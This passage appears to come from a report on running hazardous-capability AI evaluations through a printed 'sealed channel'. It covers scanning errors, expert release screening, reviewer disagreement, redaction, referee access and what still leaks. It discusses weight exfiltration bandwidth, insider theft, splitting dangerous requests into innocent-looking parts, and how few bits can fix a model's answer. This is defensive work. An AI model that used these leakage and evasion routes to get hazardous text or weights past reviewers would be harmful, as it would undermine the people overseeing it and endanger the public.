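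A file can contain more than its visible text, such as a hidden program, a record of earlier edits, the author's name or invisible characters between the words. Printing removes nearly all of this. Paper cannot infect the computer that scans it the way an office document can. However, many colour laser printers add faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number. A black-and-white printer avoids the dots, although a team might want them to help trace a stolen page.

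Printing preserves every word, number and sequence in a response, including the text of any computer program the model writes. The program will run once someone scans it and corrects the errors. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, shared its code this way in the 1990s. The printed lines had checksums to help readers correct scanning errors.

### How many errors scanning adds

Text-recognition software converts an image of a page into characters. On a page of 2,000 characters, 99 per cent accuracy leaves 20 errors, and 99.9 per cent leaves 2. Either result is tolerable in ordinary prose, because a reader who sees "tempcrature" can work out the word from the other letters. Readers can rarely correct a number this way. If the software misses the decimal point in 2.5, it produces 25, which doesn't look wrong.

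If 40 of the 2,000 characters on a page are digits, decimal points and units, and errors are equally likely anywhere on the page, about a third of pages would have at least one error in a quantity at 99 per cent accuracy, and about one in 25 would at 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's 156 questions about laboratory protocols would produce 156 pages if every response filled one page. About 52 of those pages would have such an error at the lower accuracy and about 6 at the higher.

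Genetic sequences are even more vulnerable to scanning errors. DNA is written in four letters, so if the software misreads one as another, the result still looks like a valid sequence. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so if the software drops a letter, the grouping of every letter after it changes. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy per letter, a sequence of 1,000 letters has only about a 37 per cent chance of being scanned without error. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

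CHNM's *Becoming Digital*, an older guide to digitising historical material, mentions that the journal archive JSTOR claimed 97 to 99.95 per cent accuracy for some journals, which would mean 1 to 60 errors on the example page. In a University of Michigan project, about nine in ten pages reached at least 99 per cent without manual correction. The assumed rates are therefore realistic for clean modern print, but a team cannot count on achieving the higher one.

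Newer software does worse on a much harder test. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned all 1,355 pages of a standard document collection. They measured error as the number of single-character changes needed to turn the software's text into the original, divided by the length of the longer text. The best of the seven programs with detailed results scored 0.036 and the worst 0.223, equivalent to 72 and 446 changes on a page of 2,000 characters. The collection includes magazines and financial reports with complicated layouts, and the researchers scanned some pages badly on purpose. A response printed in a single column of plain text should do far better, but each team has to measure how much better on its own equipment.

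The most accurate program in the same study, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, beat a general model with 235 billion weights. It has only 0.9 billion, which take up less than 2 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. A team can therefore scan pages on an offline computer instead of sending the images to an online service, which would release the hazardous text before anyone had reviewed it. The ranking deserves some caution, since Cui and most of the other researchers work for Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) claims an overall score about two points higher on the same benchmark, but that is also a company's report on its own product.

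The results also show that poor handling of the paper increases errors. For one program, MinerU2.5-Pro, the error score rose from 0.040 on scanned pages to 0.100 on bent or crumpled ones and 0.212 on pages photographed at an angle. Staff should keep the pages flat and use a scanner rather than a camera. They should also test several fonts on harmless text and choose one that clearly distinguishes the digit 0 from the letter O and the digit 1 from a small L.

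### How to correct the scanned text

Recognition software based on language models may introduce a subtler error. These programs use the likely wording of a sentence to read a smudged word, and this might also lead them to correct a mistake that the tested model made. If the model named the wrong chemical and the software replaced it with the right one, the graders would credit the model with knowledge it did not have. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to treat the printed page as the authoritative version and have graders check every quantity and name against it.

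In a Brazilian health survey, health workers typed in the answers from each questionnaire while a technical team scanned the same forms, and disagreements were settled by checking the paper. *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* reports that 2.67 per cent of answers were inconsistent at the first comparison. The operators of a sealed channel could run two recognition programs from different developers and have a person look only at the places where they disagree. This would miss any place where both programs made the same error.

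Checksums would work here too. The isolated machine can print one at the start of every line, as in the PGP books, and the scanning computer can calculate its own from the text it has read. A person then needs to inspect only the lines where the two don't match. This is probably the best protection for sequences and program code, where a human checker can easily lose their place.

Some tests may not need scanning, because two graders can mark 150 printed answers by hand and enter only the scores. Scanning is useful when the team wants to search the responses, compare several models or publish long extracts.

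### Whether to screen before or after scanning

If reviewers screen the responses on paper, the printed pages go straight to a desk in the controlled area, and only the pages that the reviewers clear are scanned. An ordinary office scanner is good enough for text that anyone may read, but text for a restricted group needs a computer that only that group can use. Rejected pages are never scanned, so a thief would have to carry out the paper itself.

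A scanner can sometimes pick up text under black ink, so when a page is only partly cleared, staff should photocopy the blacked-out page, check that nothing shows through and scan the photocopy. The greater weakness of reviewing pages before scanning them is that reviewers cannot search the text. Someone reading page 340 may not remember a detail on page 12 that makes page 340 more dangerous.

Scanning first solves that problem, but the scanner and recognition software then have to be inside the controlled area, on a second computer with no network connection. Reviewers can look up every mention of a chemical and compare answers side by side. However, scanning also creates a complete digital copy of the hazardous material. A thousand pages of 2,000 characters come to about 2 megabytes of plain text, which someone could copy to a memory stick in a second. To get the cleared text off the second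 computer, staff can print it again and scan it outside, which adds another round of errors, or copy it to a new drive that someone inspects.

Searches of scanned text sometimes fail. CHNM cites a Harvard project in which searches of uncorrected text succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time, so about one in 30 failed. Searching helps reviewers find related passages, but they still have to read each page, because a search that finds nothing does not establish that the page is harmless.

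Screening the paper before scanning it seems better for a few hundred pages, especially on subjects where one answer could contribute to mass casualties. Scanning first makes sense when there are too many pages for reviewers to remember and compare. A team could also combine the two by having reviewers remove the plainly dangerous pages by hand before anyone scans the rest inside the controlled area.

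### Faults a supervisor should look for

A rehearsal with harmless prompts can reveal many of the faults. The supervisor can plant errors in the typed prompts, as Barchard and colleagues did, and count how many the staff catch. Because the text is harmless, the supervisor can also compare the scanned version with the model's original output. The team can then report the error rate of its own staff and equipment alongside its results.

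Missing pages are the most urgent fault once real testing begins. Many printers count the sheets they print, and the increase over a session should equal the number of pages in the register, including spoiled ones. If the count rises by 214 and the register lists 213 pages, work should stop until someone finds the missing page. The supervisor should also count the pages in the cabinet from time to time, since a page can disappear without causing any discrepancy in the register.

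Unlogged prompts are harder to spot because they may leave no paper. A curious operator could type a question that nobody approved, read the answer on the screen and print nothing. An honest operator might rerun a prompt because the first response looked odd, which gives the model a second chance on that prompt alone. The software should number every submission consecutively and immediately print a line for it, so that a missing line leaves a gap in the numbers. At the end of the session, the supervisor compares the printed lines with the approved list and asks about every extra one.

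The machine should also print each prompt, exactly as it received it, at the top of the response. The supervisor can then compare the printed prompt with the copy in the sealed envelope, using the checksum if there is one. Without a checksum, the supervisor may have time to compare only a sample. Even if 50 randomly chosen prompts all match, the true rate of mismatches could still be as high as about 6 per cent. When a prompt does not match, nobody should correct the printout by hand, because the model answered the question that the operator typed. The team should keep that response, label it as the answer to a different question and run the approved wording under a new number.

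## Expert screening before release

Release screening begins after staff match each response to its prompt. Several research teams have described how they screened hazardous material, and a few have measured how often experts agree about it. Nobody seems to have measured how often such reviewers let something dangerous through, so any estimate of that risk has to rely on assumed rates or figures from other fields.

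### Five ways to treat a response

Reviewers can release a response in full, redact it, summarise it, report only its score or withhold it. Full release is suitable for refusals and for answers found in ordinary textbooks. Redaction works when the danger lies in a few details, such as a temperature or a strain of bacteria, and the rest makes sense without them. It fails when a reader with some training can work out the missing details from the surrounding sentences.

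A summary avoids that problem because a reviewer writes it from scratch. A policymaker who reads "The model found the real cause of the failed experiment and suggested a workable repair" learns a good deal about the model without learning what the repair was. A score reveals even less and is enough for most comparisons between models. It makes sense to withhold even the score if it would mainly help an attacker choose a model.

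A team can give different readers different versions of a response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from an association of AI developers, divides information from biological evaluations into what can be public, what should go only to trusted expert networks and what should stay private. Under its cautious default, information moves to a wider audience only when confidence in sharing it is high. A team could publish the score for a response, give a government agency the summary and keep the full text in a safe.

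The default matters most when reviewers run out of time. If every page is withheld until reviewers justify its release, unread pages stay in the cabinet, whereas a public default would release them.

### What makes a response hazardous

Specificity is the easiest criterion to apply. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) rates responses about biology on a four-level scale that a release panel could borrow. Level 0 is a refusal or a redirection to safety, and Level 1 is general educational discussion. A Level 2 response breaks a task into abstract steps that nobody could carry out as written. A Level 3 response begins to look like a procedure someone could follow. A panel could clear Levels 0 and 1 fairly quickly and spend most of its time on Levels 2 and 3.

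For redaction, reviewers need to know which details to look for. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, list five kinds of excessive technical detail:

- exact quantities, such as an infectious dose
- methods for growing, purifying or preserving an agent
- details that help turn an agent into something an attacker can disperse
- instructions for modifying an agent
- ways to make or obtain an agent outside regulated channels

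Reviewers also have to consider whether the response is correct. A team can publish wrong answers more freely, because a specific recipe that doesn't work is much less dangerous than a vague one that does. But an answer with one wrong temperature is nearly as useful as a perfect one to anybody who can spot the mistake. Reviewers also need to screen the grader's comments, because a wrong answer printed beside its correction gives the reader the right answer.

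Novelty is harder to judge, because "already public" could describe the first result of a web search or a doctoral thesis that few people have read. A model that gathers ten obscure facts on one page has saved the reader a lot of work, even if each fact was already public. Reviewers also have to be careful how they check, because entering a distinctive phrase from a hazardous answer into a search engine sends that phrase to the search company. They can search for general terms instead, or use an offline library of papers.

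Advice on a step that usually fails might remove the main obstacle to a harmful project, while an equally detailed explanation of a technique that every biology student learns would remove no real obstacle. Only someone who has done similar laboratory work is likely to know the difference. Provatas and colleagues divide misuse into ten stages, from reconnaissance through scale-up to what happens after an attack, and reviewers could label each response with the stage it would help.

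The labels would also help reviewers notice harmless pieces that combine into something harmful. Provatas and colleagues warn that a user can split a dangerous objective into requests that each look innocent. Three responses in a test might likewise cover how to obtain, grow and store a material, and a reviewer who approved them one by one could release all three. Someone should therefore read the whole package just before release, together with everything the team has already published.

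A form with fixed questions helps reviewers apply these criteria consistently. The *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web tool for life scientists, consists of yes/no questions that biorisk experts wrote, each with an explanation and examples from the literature. Answering such questions may not change reviewers' judgments much, however. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked students to rate the risk of real projects before and after they worked through questions adapted from US government guidance, and the average rating barely changed. The form may be more useful for recording why two reviewers disagree. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers write down which harm they expect and how it would come about.

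### Who should review

Each response needs a specialist who can tell whether it is correct and someone who understands how people misuse such information. One person may have both kinds of knowledge, but many good virologists have never thought much about weapons, and a security analyst may miss a fatal mistake in a protocol. A test that covers biology, chemistry and computer security needs different specialists for each subject.

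The people who wrote the questions or hope to publish the results should not make the decision, because they have a stake in the outcome. The evidence for this kind of bias is limited. Greene and colleagues expected reviewers who were excited about a project, or familiar with its topic, to rate it less risky, but they found no significant correlation. Their reviewers had no stake in the projects, though, so the result is weak evidence about people who do.

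Prior knowledge is a separate reason to exclude question authors. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated conversations between chatbots and simulated users. One had helped to develop the simulated users and knew how much risk each was meant to show, so the researchers excluded that clinician's ratings of the users' risk and realism. Someone who wrote a laboratory question likewise knows the right answer and may read it into a vague response.

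Reviewers should also be independent of the model's developer. A developer has an interest in publishing reassuring results and may label an embarrassing one an information hazard to justify withholding it. If only the developer's staff have the necessary expertise, an outsider should at least see every page they decide to withhold.

Hiding some information from reviewers can also reduce bias in their judgements. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts labelled outputs without seeing the model's name, the automated scores or each other's labels. In a sealed channel, a custodian could cover the model's name on the printed page. Teams should also limit the number of reviewers, because each one reads the hazardous text and will remember some of it.

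### How often experts agree

Greene and colleagues provide the most relevant measurements of agreement among biosecurity reviewers. They recruited 18 people with experience of reviewing dual-use research and gave them descriptions of four projects from iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition for students. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project, and for two projects their ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. The experts' ratings varied about as much as those of the 49 students who also took part.

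The experts also disagreed about what to do. Greene and colleagues offered them eight measures, from extra training to stopping the project, and two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60 per cent of them. Agreement was highest, at 81 per cent, on whether to modify or stop a project, because few experts wanted to do either. On the six milder measures, which included a communication plan that might redact details, two experts agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from random yes-or-no answers.

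These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in a real panel. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, and the reviewers worked alone and could not ask the project teams for more information. But most cases in release screening are also borderline once the obviously harmless pages have been cleared.

Experts seem to agree more when they rate a specific text against a detailed marking scheme. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to score 50 model responses for harm without seeing the model's name or any automated score. Their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. When they sorted the responses into three verdicts, their agreement beyond chance was 0.68 on a similar scale.

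One specialist nevertheless gave consistently lower scores, averaging 36 out of 100 while the others averaged 44 and 46. If a team withheld every response scoring above 40, many would be released or withheld depending on who reviewed them. The team should therefore have all its reviewers score the same practice pages and discuss the differences before it sets a threshold.

The two studies use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that experts agree more easily on what a text contains than on what to do about it. Release screening requires both judgements. A panel could record them separately, to distinguish reviewers who both rate a response at Level 3 but disagree about releasing it from reviewers who can't agree on whether the procedure would work.

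High agreement among reviewers does not show that they are right, because specialists with the same training might all overlook the same danger.

### How to settle a dispute

Reviewers should decide privately before they discuss the responses. Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members reflect alone and then each state their view in full before discussion starts, so that confident or senior members are less likely to sway the others. In a sealed channel, each reviewer could write a decision and a reason on a separate form and hand it to the custodian. The reviewers would then exchange forms and discuss only the responses they disagree on.

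If the reviewers still disagree after discussion, another reviewer can decide, as a third expert did in the phone-agent study. Until then, the team should withhold the response, because they cannot take back a released page.

A majority vote is risky because a lone objector may have noticed something the others missed. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* provides some indirect evidence from a review of health-policy studies. Three reviewers rated the strength of each study separately, and their agreement on the overall rating was only 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance. After discussion, they settled on a joint rating for each study, which matched the lowest of the three original ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six.

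The researchers concluded that discussion helps reviewers find faults, though the harshest critic may simply be hard to argue with. Either explanation suggests that a panel that discusses its decisions will tend towards caution, which seems acceptable when the mistake to avoid is releasing a recipe for a weapon.

A small panel may have no dissenter. Two of the eight experts who assessed one of the iGEM projects, on using insects to spread protective viruses to crops, wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts held this view, a random panel of five would have a 24 per cent chance of including none. For a panel of two, the same calculation gives 56 per cent. Members who already agree also tend to become more certain as they talk, so a team could ask one reviewer to argue against each doubtful release.

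Reviewers can also be too cautious and object to everything. The panel can require anyone who objects to identify the passage and explain the harm it could cause. Redacting the passage is often enough to resolve the objection. The author can suggest new wording but should not vote. Someone outside the project should hear appeals, because otherwise an overcautious panel could suppress a whole evaluation and nobody could challenge it.

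### How many hazardous responses get through

Suppose, for illustration, that 25 of 500 responses are hazardous and that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the hazardous ones. That reviewer would miss 2.5 on average. If a second reviewer also catches 90 per cent and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, together they would miss 0.25 on average. But if the second reviewer catches only 60 per cent of what the first missed, together they would miss one on average.

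| Screening | Hazardous responses missed, on average | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.5 | 93% |
| Two reviewers, fully independent | 0.25 | 22% |
| Two reviewers, the second catching 60% of what the first missed | 1 | 64% |

The right-hand column assumes that each response is equally easy to miss. Even with two fully independent reviewers, the team would release something hazardous in more than one test out of five. The 60 per cent case is probably more realistic for reviewers with similar training, because they are likely to miss the same responses. Two reviewers from different backgrounds could help more than the two most eminent specialists in the same field.

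Adding a second reviewer also means that more harmless responses are withheld. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the 475 harmless responses, one reviewer would hold back about 24 of them. Two independent reviewers, either of whom can block a release, would hold back about 46. The reviewers should be able to clear some of these by discussing them, but that takes time.

The closest measured miss rates come from medical researchers, who screen thousands of abstracts to find the few that belong in a review. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which a single reviewer missed 13.4 per cent of the relevant studies and two reviewers missed 2.5 per cent. Two fully independent reviewers would have missed about 1.8 per cent. The real pairs did slightly worse, though the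 difference is well within the trial's margin of error.

At those rates, one reviewer would miss about three of the 25 hazardous responses, and two would miss about 0.6 on average. These figures may be optimistic, because deciding whether an abstract belongs in a medical review is probably easier than recognising a dangerous laboratory tip.

Individual reviewers can also be far worse than the average. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier analysis in which single screeners missed a median of 5 per cent of studies (range 0 to 58 per cent). A reviewer who missed 58 per cent would miss 14 or 15 of the 25.

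A team can look for such a reviewer by mixing test pages into the pile. The pages could contain harmless details that the team has declared off limits for the exercise, such as the steps of a common baking recipe. This would test attention more than expertise. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 planted pages could still have a true miss rate of about 14 per cent, so passing would rule out only quite poor performance.

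### Whether software can do the first pass

Reading 500 responses is tedious, so a team may want software to pick out the pages that need an expert. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried a simple version of this with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They wanted to show that an outside evaluator could examine a private training dataset without seeing it. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on mock data, and EleutherAI could check the code before it ran on the real dataset.

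The evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three biological agents that served as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected these and gave the evaluator only a summary. This is a documented case of release screening in an AI evaluation, although the screeners checked training data instead of model responses and worked for the organisation that hosted the data.

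EleutherAI compared the flagged documents with those already known to be relevant. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search flagged.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The bacterium was easier to find, probably because its name has fewer written variations. For RSV, about nine in ten of the documents the search flagged were irrelevant, and it missed four in ten of the relevant ones. These figures measure the keyword search, not how accurately EleutherAI's staff inspected the results.

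The low recall is a more serious problem for release screening than low precision, which would only waste the reviewers' time. If experts read only those of the 500 responses flagged by a search with a recall of 0.6, ten of the 25 hazardous ones would be released unread.

A language model can screen papers by their meaning, not just by matching words. Sharma and colleagues began with 52,713 papers on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before peer review, and used keywords to narrow them to 2,361. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. It scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria.

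The model was not very consistent across its three runs. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the level researchers commonly accept for tentative conclusions. Two of the least reliable criteria covered routes for making or obtaining an agent and details relevant to weapons, the information a release panel most needs to find. Human experts did not check the results on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers would have worried an experienced reviewer.

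The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 papers an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. A sealed channel could not use GPT-4.1, because it runs on OpenAI's servers. A team could run gpt-oss-120b on an offline computer, but at the same threshold that model would probably flag far fewer pages.

Jin and colleagues had three human experts and an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, score the same 50 responses for harm. The judge ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts, with a correlation of 0.63, but its scores averaged 18 points higher. Its score for an individual response could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points below the experts' average to 50 above. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

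A release panel could use software in the same way, to put the most worrying pages first so that reviewers read them while they are still fresh. For a few hundred responses, people should still read every page. With tens of thousands, a team would have to rely on software for some decisions, and reviewers should read a random sample of the pages it cleared.

### Whether outsiders can check the results

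Careful screening can leave readers with little evidence. Provatas and colleagues tested two AI agents built for biology, Biomni and K-Dense Analyst, and three general chatbots on ten kinds of hazardous task. They withheld the exact prompts, biological sequences and detailed outputs, and published only a level from 0 to 3 for each system and task. They shared the findings with the makers of the two agents in advance.

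The paper reports that the agents reached Level 2 or 3 in all 20 of their tests, while the chatbots declined to help in 23 of 30. Readers can't tell from the paper whether any of the Level 3 responses would have worked in a laboratory. It also gives no figure for agreement between scorers, so readers have to trust that another biologist would have assigned the same levels.

The case for withholding the full text is still strong, because a published recipe is permanently available to everyone and most readers of an evaluation would learn little from the details. A minister deciding whether to regulate a model needs to know that it can repair a failed experiment with a dangerous virus, but does not need the instructions.

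Critics can reply that a claim outsiders cannot check is hardly scientific. A developer might hide a bad result by calling it an "information hazard", and a campaigner might exaggerate a frightening one. Even honest scores can mislead readers who cannot see the responses. The 18-point gap between the automated judge and the specialists was discovered only because the specialists read them.

Secrecy about the screening itself makes this worse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how three British research funders began to review grant applications for potential misuse in 2005. It reports that, in general, little information became public about how such assessments worked in practice. A team that withholds its results can still publish its screening criteria, its reviewers' qualifications and how many responses it released, redacted and withheld.

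The best answer to the complaint is to let vetted referees read material withheld from the public. Microsoft did this for a study published in *Science*. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the biosecurity organisation IBBIS holds the sensitive data and software and shares them under tiered access, so that other researchers can repeat and extend the work. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement for an information hazard.

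*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies a similar principle to software and ties the conditions of access to the level of risk. Evaluators could do the same for access to their results. A university researcher might receive redacted responses after an identity check, while a referee who wanted to read the most dangerous pages would have to visit the controlled area.

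That referee should choose a random sample of responses instead of letting the team select them. The referee could score them without seeing the original marks and publish a signed statement on how closely the two sets of marks agree. If the team publishes a hash of the complete file when testing ends, the referee can also confirm that nobody has altered the responses since.

Teams can also publish more than a headline score without releasing hazardous text. Jin and colleagues keep their dual-use prompts and responses under controlled access but offer the scores for individual items and the scripts that produced the results, so outsiders can check the statistics. OpenMined could publish the code for the search because EleutherAI's stand-ins were harmless. A team using a sealed channel could run a few ordinary laboratory questions through the whole procedure and publish the prompts, responses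 and reviewers' forms in full.

*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) offers a less convincing substitute. Richter claimed that Google's Gemini had given him hazardous information about poisons and anthrax. He withheld the four conversations and had Gemini's own browser agent read them and answer true or false to statements about their contents. The agent could confirm that a conversation contained certain material, but not that the material was correct, and it was made by Google, whose model he was criticising.

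Giving referees access requires someone to store the material, check applicants and answer requests for years after the original team has moved on. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this. A small research group is unlikely to have that kind of money, but it could ask an existing biosecurity organisation to hold the pages, or agree with one or two referees before testing starts that they will read everything before the custodian destroys it.

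## What still leaks

Only printed pages should leave a sealed channel, so the printer can leak only as much as fits on them. This limit protects a very large secret, such as a model's weights, better than a small one, such as a very short dangerous answer.

### Why paper protects the weights but not the text

Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, which matches the figure in Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits a character, holds 24,000 bits, so printing the model would take about 47 million pages. At 40 pages a minute, a printer would have to run day and night for more than two years, and the paper would weigh over 200 tonnes.

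Other secrets can be much larger or smaller. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves, is usually 10 to 200 megabytes, according to the blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. A team could use an adapter to train an open-weight model in a hazardous subject.

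| Secret | Size | Pages of 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 520 million |
| Llama 3 70B, 16 bits a weight | 140 gigabytes | 47 million |
| Llama 3 70B, 4 bits a weight | 35 gigabytes | 12 million |
| Large adapter | 200 megabytes | 67,000 |
| Small adapter | 10 megabytes | 3,300 |
| Hazardous protocol | 3 to 6 kilobytes | 1 or 2 |

Compression wouldn't make it practical to steal the whole model on paper. Even if someone shrank the 140 gigabytes a hundredfold, the printout would run to about 470,000 pages. A small adapter is easier to steal because the model it modifies is already public and the printout would take only 3,300 pages, or about seven packs of office paper. The page count should still expose anyone who prints that much, and a few scanning errors could ruin the copy. But the safety margin is thousands of times smaller than for a full uncompressed model,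 so a team that uses an adapter should guard the file as carefully as secret weights.

Developers can apply the same principle to a network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and staff could notice the unusual traffic and block it. But the limits still have to let customers' traffic through. The blog post estimates very roughly that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a leading model, so a thief who took over the whole connection could copy such a model in a day. A sealed test that prints 1,000 pages releases 3 megabytes, and printing Llama 3 70B would take nearly 47,000 tests of that size. Anthropic says that it may eventually need to keep its weights on air-gapped networks.

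A hazardous protocol of one or two pages prints as easily as a harmless one. Paper protects the weights because it can carry little data, but it does not protect anyone from dangerous text. That protection depends entirely on release screening and on the people who handle the pages. The blog post makes the same distinction about limits on network traffic, which make theft harder but do not stop a user from asking a dangerous question.

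It is somewhat reassuring that the paper channel protects the model's weights, even though printed responses can still leak. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that a model would contribute to a weapon mostly by helping with long processes over repeated conversations. An attacker could keep asking follow-up questions with stolen weights, but not with a leaked page. This is less reassuring if the test includes long conversations, because the transcript may already contain the follow-ups that an attacker would have asked.

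### How little information can help

Even a short text can be dangerous, because a reader who knows most of a subject may need only one correction. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, using two of Anthropic's models. The smaller model, Haiku, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming. It then sent ten yes/no questions about its solution to the larger model, Opus, and revised its answer using the replies, which carried one bit each. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, the ten replies led to a correct answer in 7 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

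Much of this gain came from asking the questions. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19 per cent of its mistakes on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 per cent when Opus answered them. In geometry the figures were 28 and 37 per cent, and on one set of competition problems Haiku did slightly better alone. The ten bits from Opus helped on most of the tests, but by less than the headline range implies.

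The transcripts are more useful here than the averages. In 37 per cent of the successful revisions, Haiku's approach was mostly sound and Opus's replies exposed one or two misunderstandings. The blog post describing these transcripts also notes that no series of yes/no questions will supply knowledge that the smaller model lacks altogether. If people are similar, a single released detail could get a trained chemist past a step where they are stuck but be useless to a beginner. Reviewers deciding what to redact should therefore consider whether each detail could help a trained chemist.

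### Text released by mistake

Screening will miss some hazardous responses. At the miss rates from medical research, two reviewers would overlook, on average, about 0.6 of the 25 hazardous responses in the earlier example of 500. The simplest way to lower that risk is to publish less. If the team publishes 20 of the cleared responses, chosen at random, the expected number of hazardous ones falls from 0.6 to about 0.025, or roughly one hazardous response published in every 40 tests. Choosing the 20 from harmless subjects would lower it further, but readers would learn little about how the model handles dangerous subjects.

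The team can also release the cleared responses in stages. It might send them to a few vetted outsiders a month before publication and ask them to report anything worrying. They could then spot a mistake while the team can still ask for every copy back.

After publication, the team can remove a file from its website, but announcing that a particular page was too dangerous would send people looking for it. The team should decide before the release who may take a document down and what that person will say. A vague explanation is probably safest. Reviewers can judge a response only by what they know at the time, so a harmless passage can become hazardous later if another laboratory publishes the missing step.

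### What typists and reviewers remember

Nobody could memorise a model. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated that an adult retains around a billion bits from experience, about a thousandth of the information in Llama 3 70B. Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer measured what people actually remember, whereas such estimates often rely on guesswork from the number of connections between brain cells. Landauer's figure is rough, but the conclusion would hold even if it were off by a factor of ten.

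A temperature or the order of two steps is easy to remember, and a team can't rely on reviewers to forget it. Thalheimer (2010), in *How Much Do People Forget?*, reviewed learning experiments in which people forgot from 0 to 94 per cent of what they had learned. Even over three days to a week, the losses ranged from 2 to 89 per cent. How much reviewers forget will depend on the material and how closely they studied it, and they have to study the dangerous pages very closely.

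Traces of memory can also last for most of a lifetime. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) describe how Richard Atkinson relearned lists of words 67 years after first learning them for his dissertation. He did not consciously recognise the lists, but he relearned them considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one. This suggests that someone who seems to have forgotten a procedure might relearn it quickly. It does not show that a reviewer could recite a protocol decades later, since the evidence comes from one man and lists he had learned deliberately.

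The most effective measure is to let fewer people read the responses. The operator does not need to read them. Software can send each response to the printer without showing it on the screen, the printer can deliver pages face down, and the custodian can put them into an envelope. An operator with no training in the subject would also retain less from a glance, but would be more likely to mistype a chemical name.

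Reviewers have to read everything they judge. The team could divide the pages so that each reviewer sees only part of the material, but someone still has to read the whole package before release, and that person ends up knowing more than anyone else. Choosing someone who already works with the material helps, because a specialist who knows the whole procedure learns almost nothing from reading it again, although one who knows nearly all of it may learn the missing part.

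### Insiders who mean to take something

Measures against forgetful or careless staff do little to stop someone who intends to steal. Anthropic requires employees who want access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A sealed channel could apply the same rule to the room and the cabinet that holds the pages, so that nobody opens either one alone.

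Anthropic's 2025 standard promised strong controls against employees, but excluded those who already have access to the systems that run the weights or can request it. The operator of a sealed channel belongs to the excluded group, and a custodian or reviewer has comparable access to the hazardous text. A large developer's published security standard therefore gives little assurance about the people who matter most here.

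Pairing staff makes theft harder because a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague. It also gives a second person the chance to read the pages. The team could seat that person where they can see the operator's hands but not the paper.

Outsiders may also coerce staff into helping with an attack, which Anthropic includes in its list of threats. A team can publish its reviewers' qualifications without their names, so that readers can judge the panel but its members are harder to find. Background checks and confidentiality agreements may discourage some people and exclude others, but an honest reviewer who changes their mind years later will still know what they learned.

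### Stray copies

By the time two graders have marked a response, it can exist in six places: a file on the model's computer, the print queue, the printed page, the second grader's copy, the scanned image and the recognised text. An evaluation with 500 responses can therefore produce 3,000 copies. An inventory that lists each kind of copy, where it is and who will destroy it makes them manageable.

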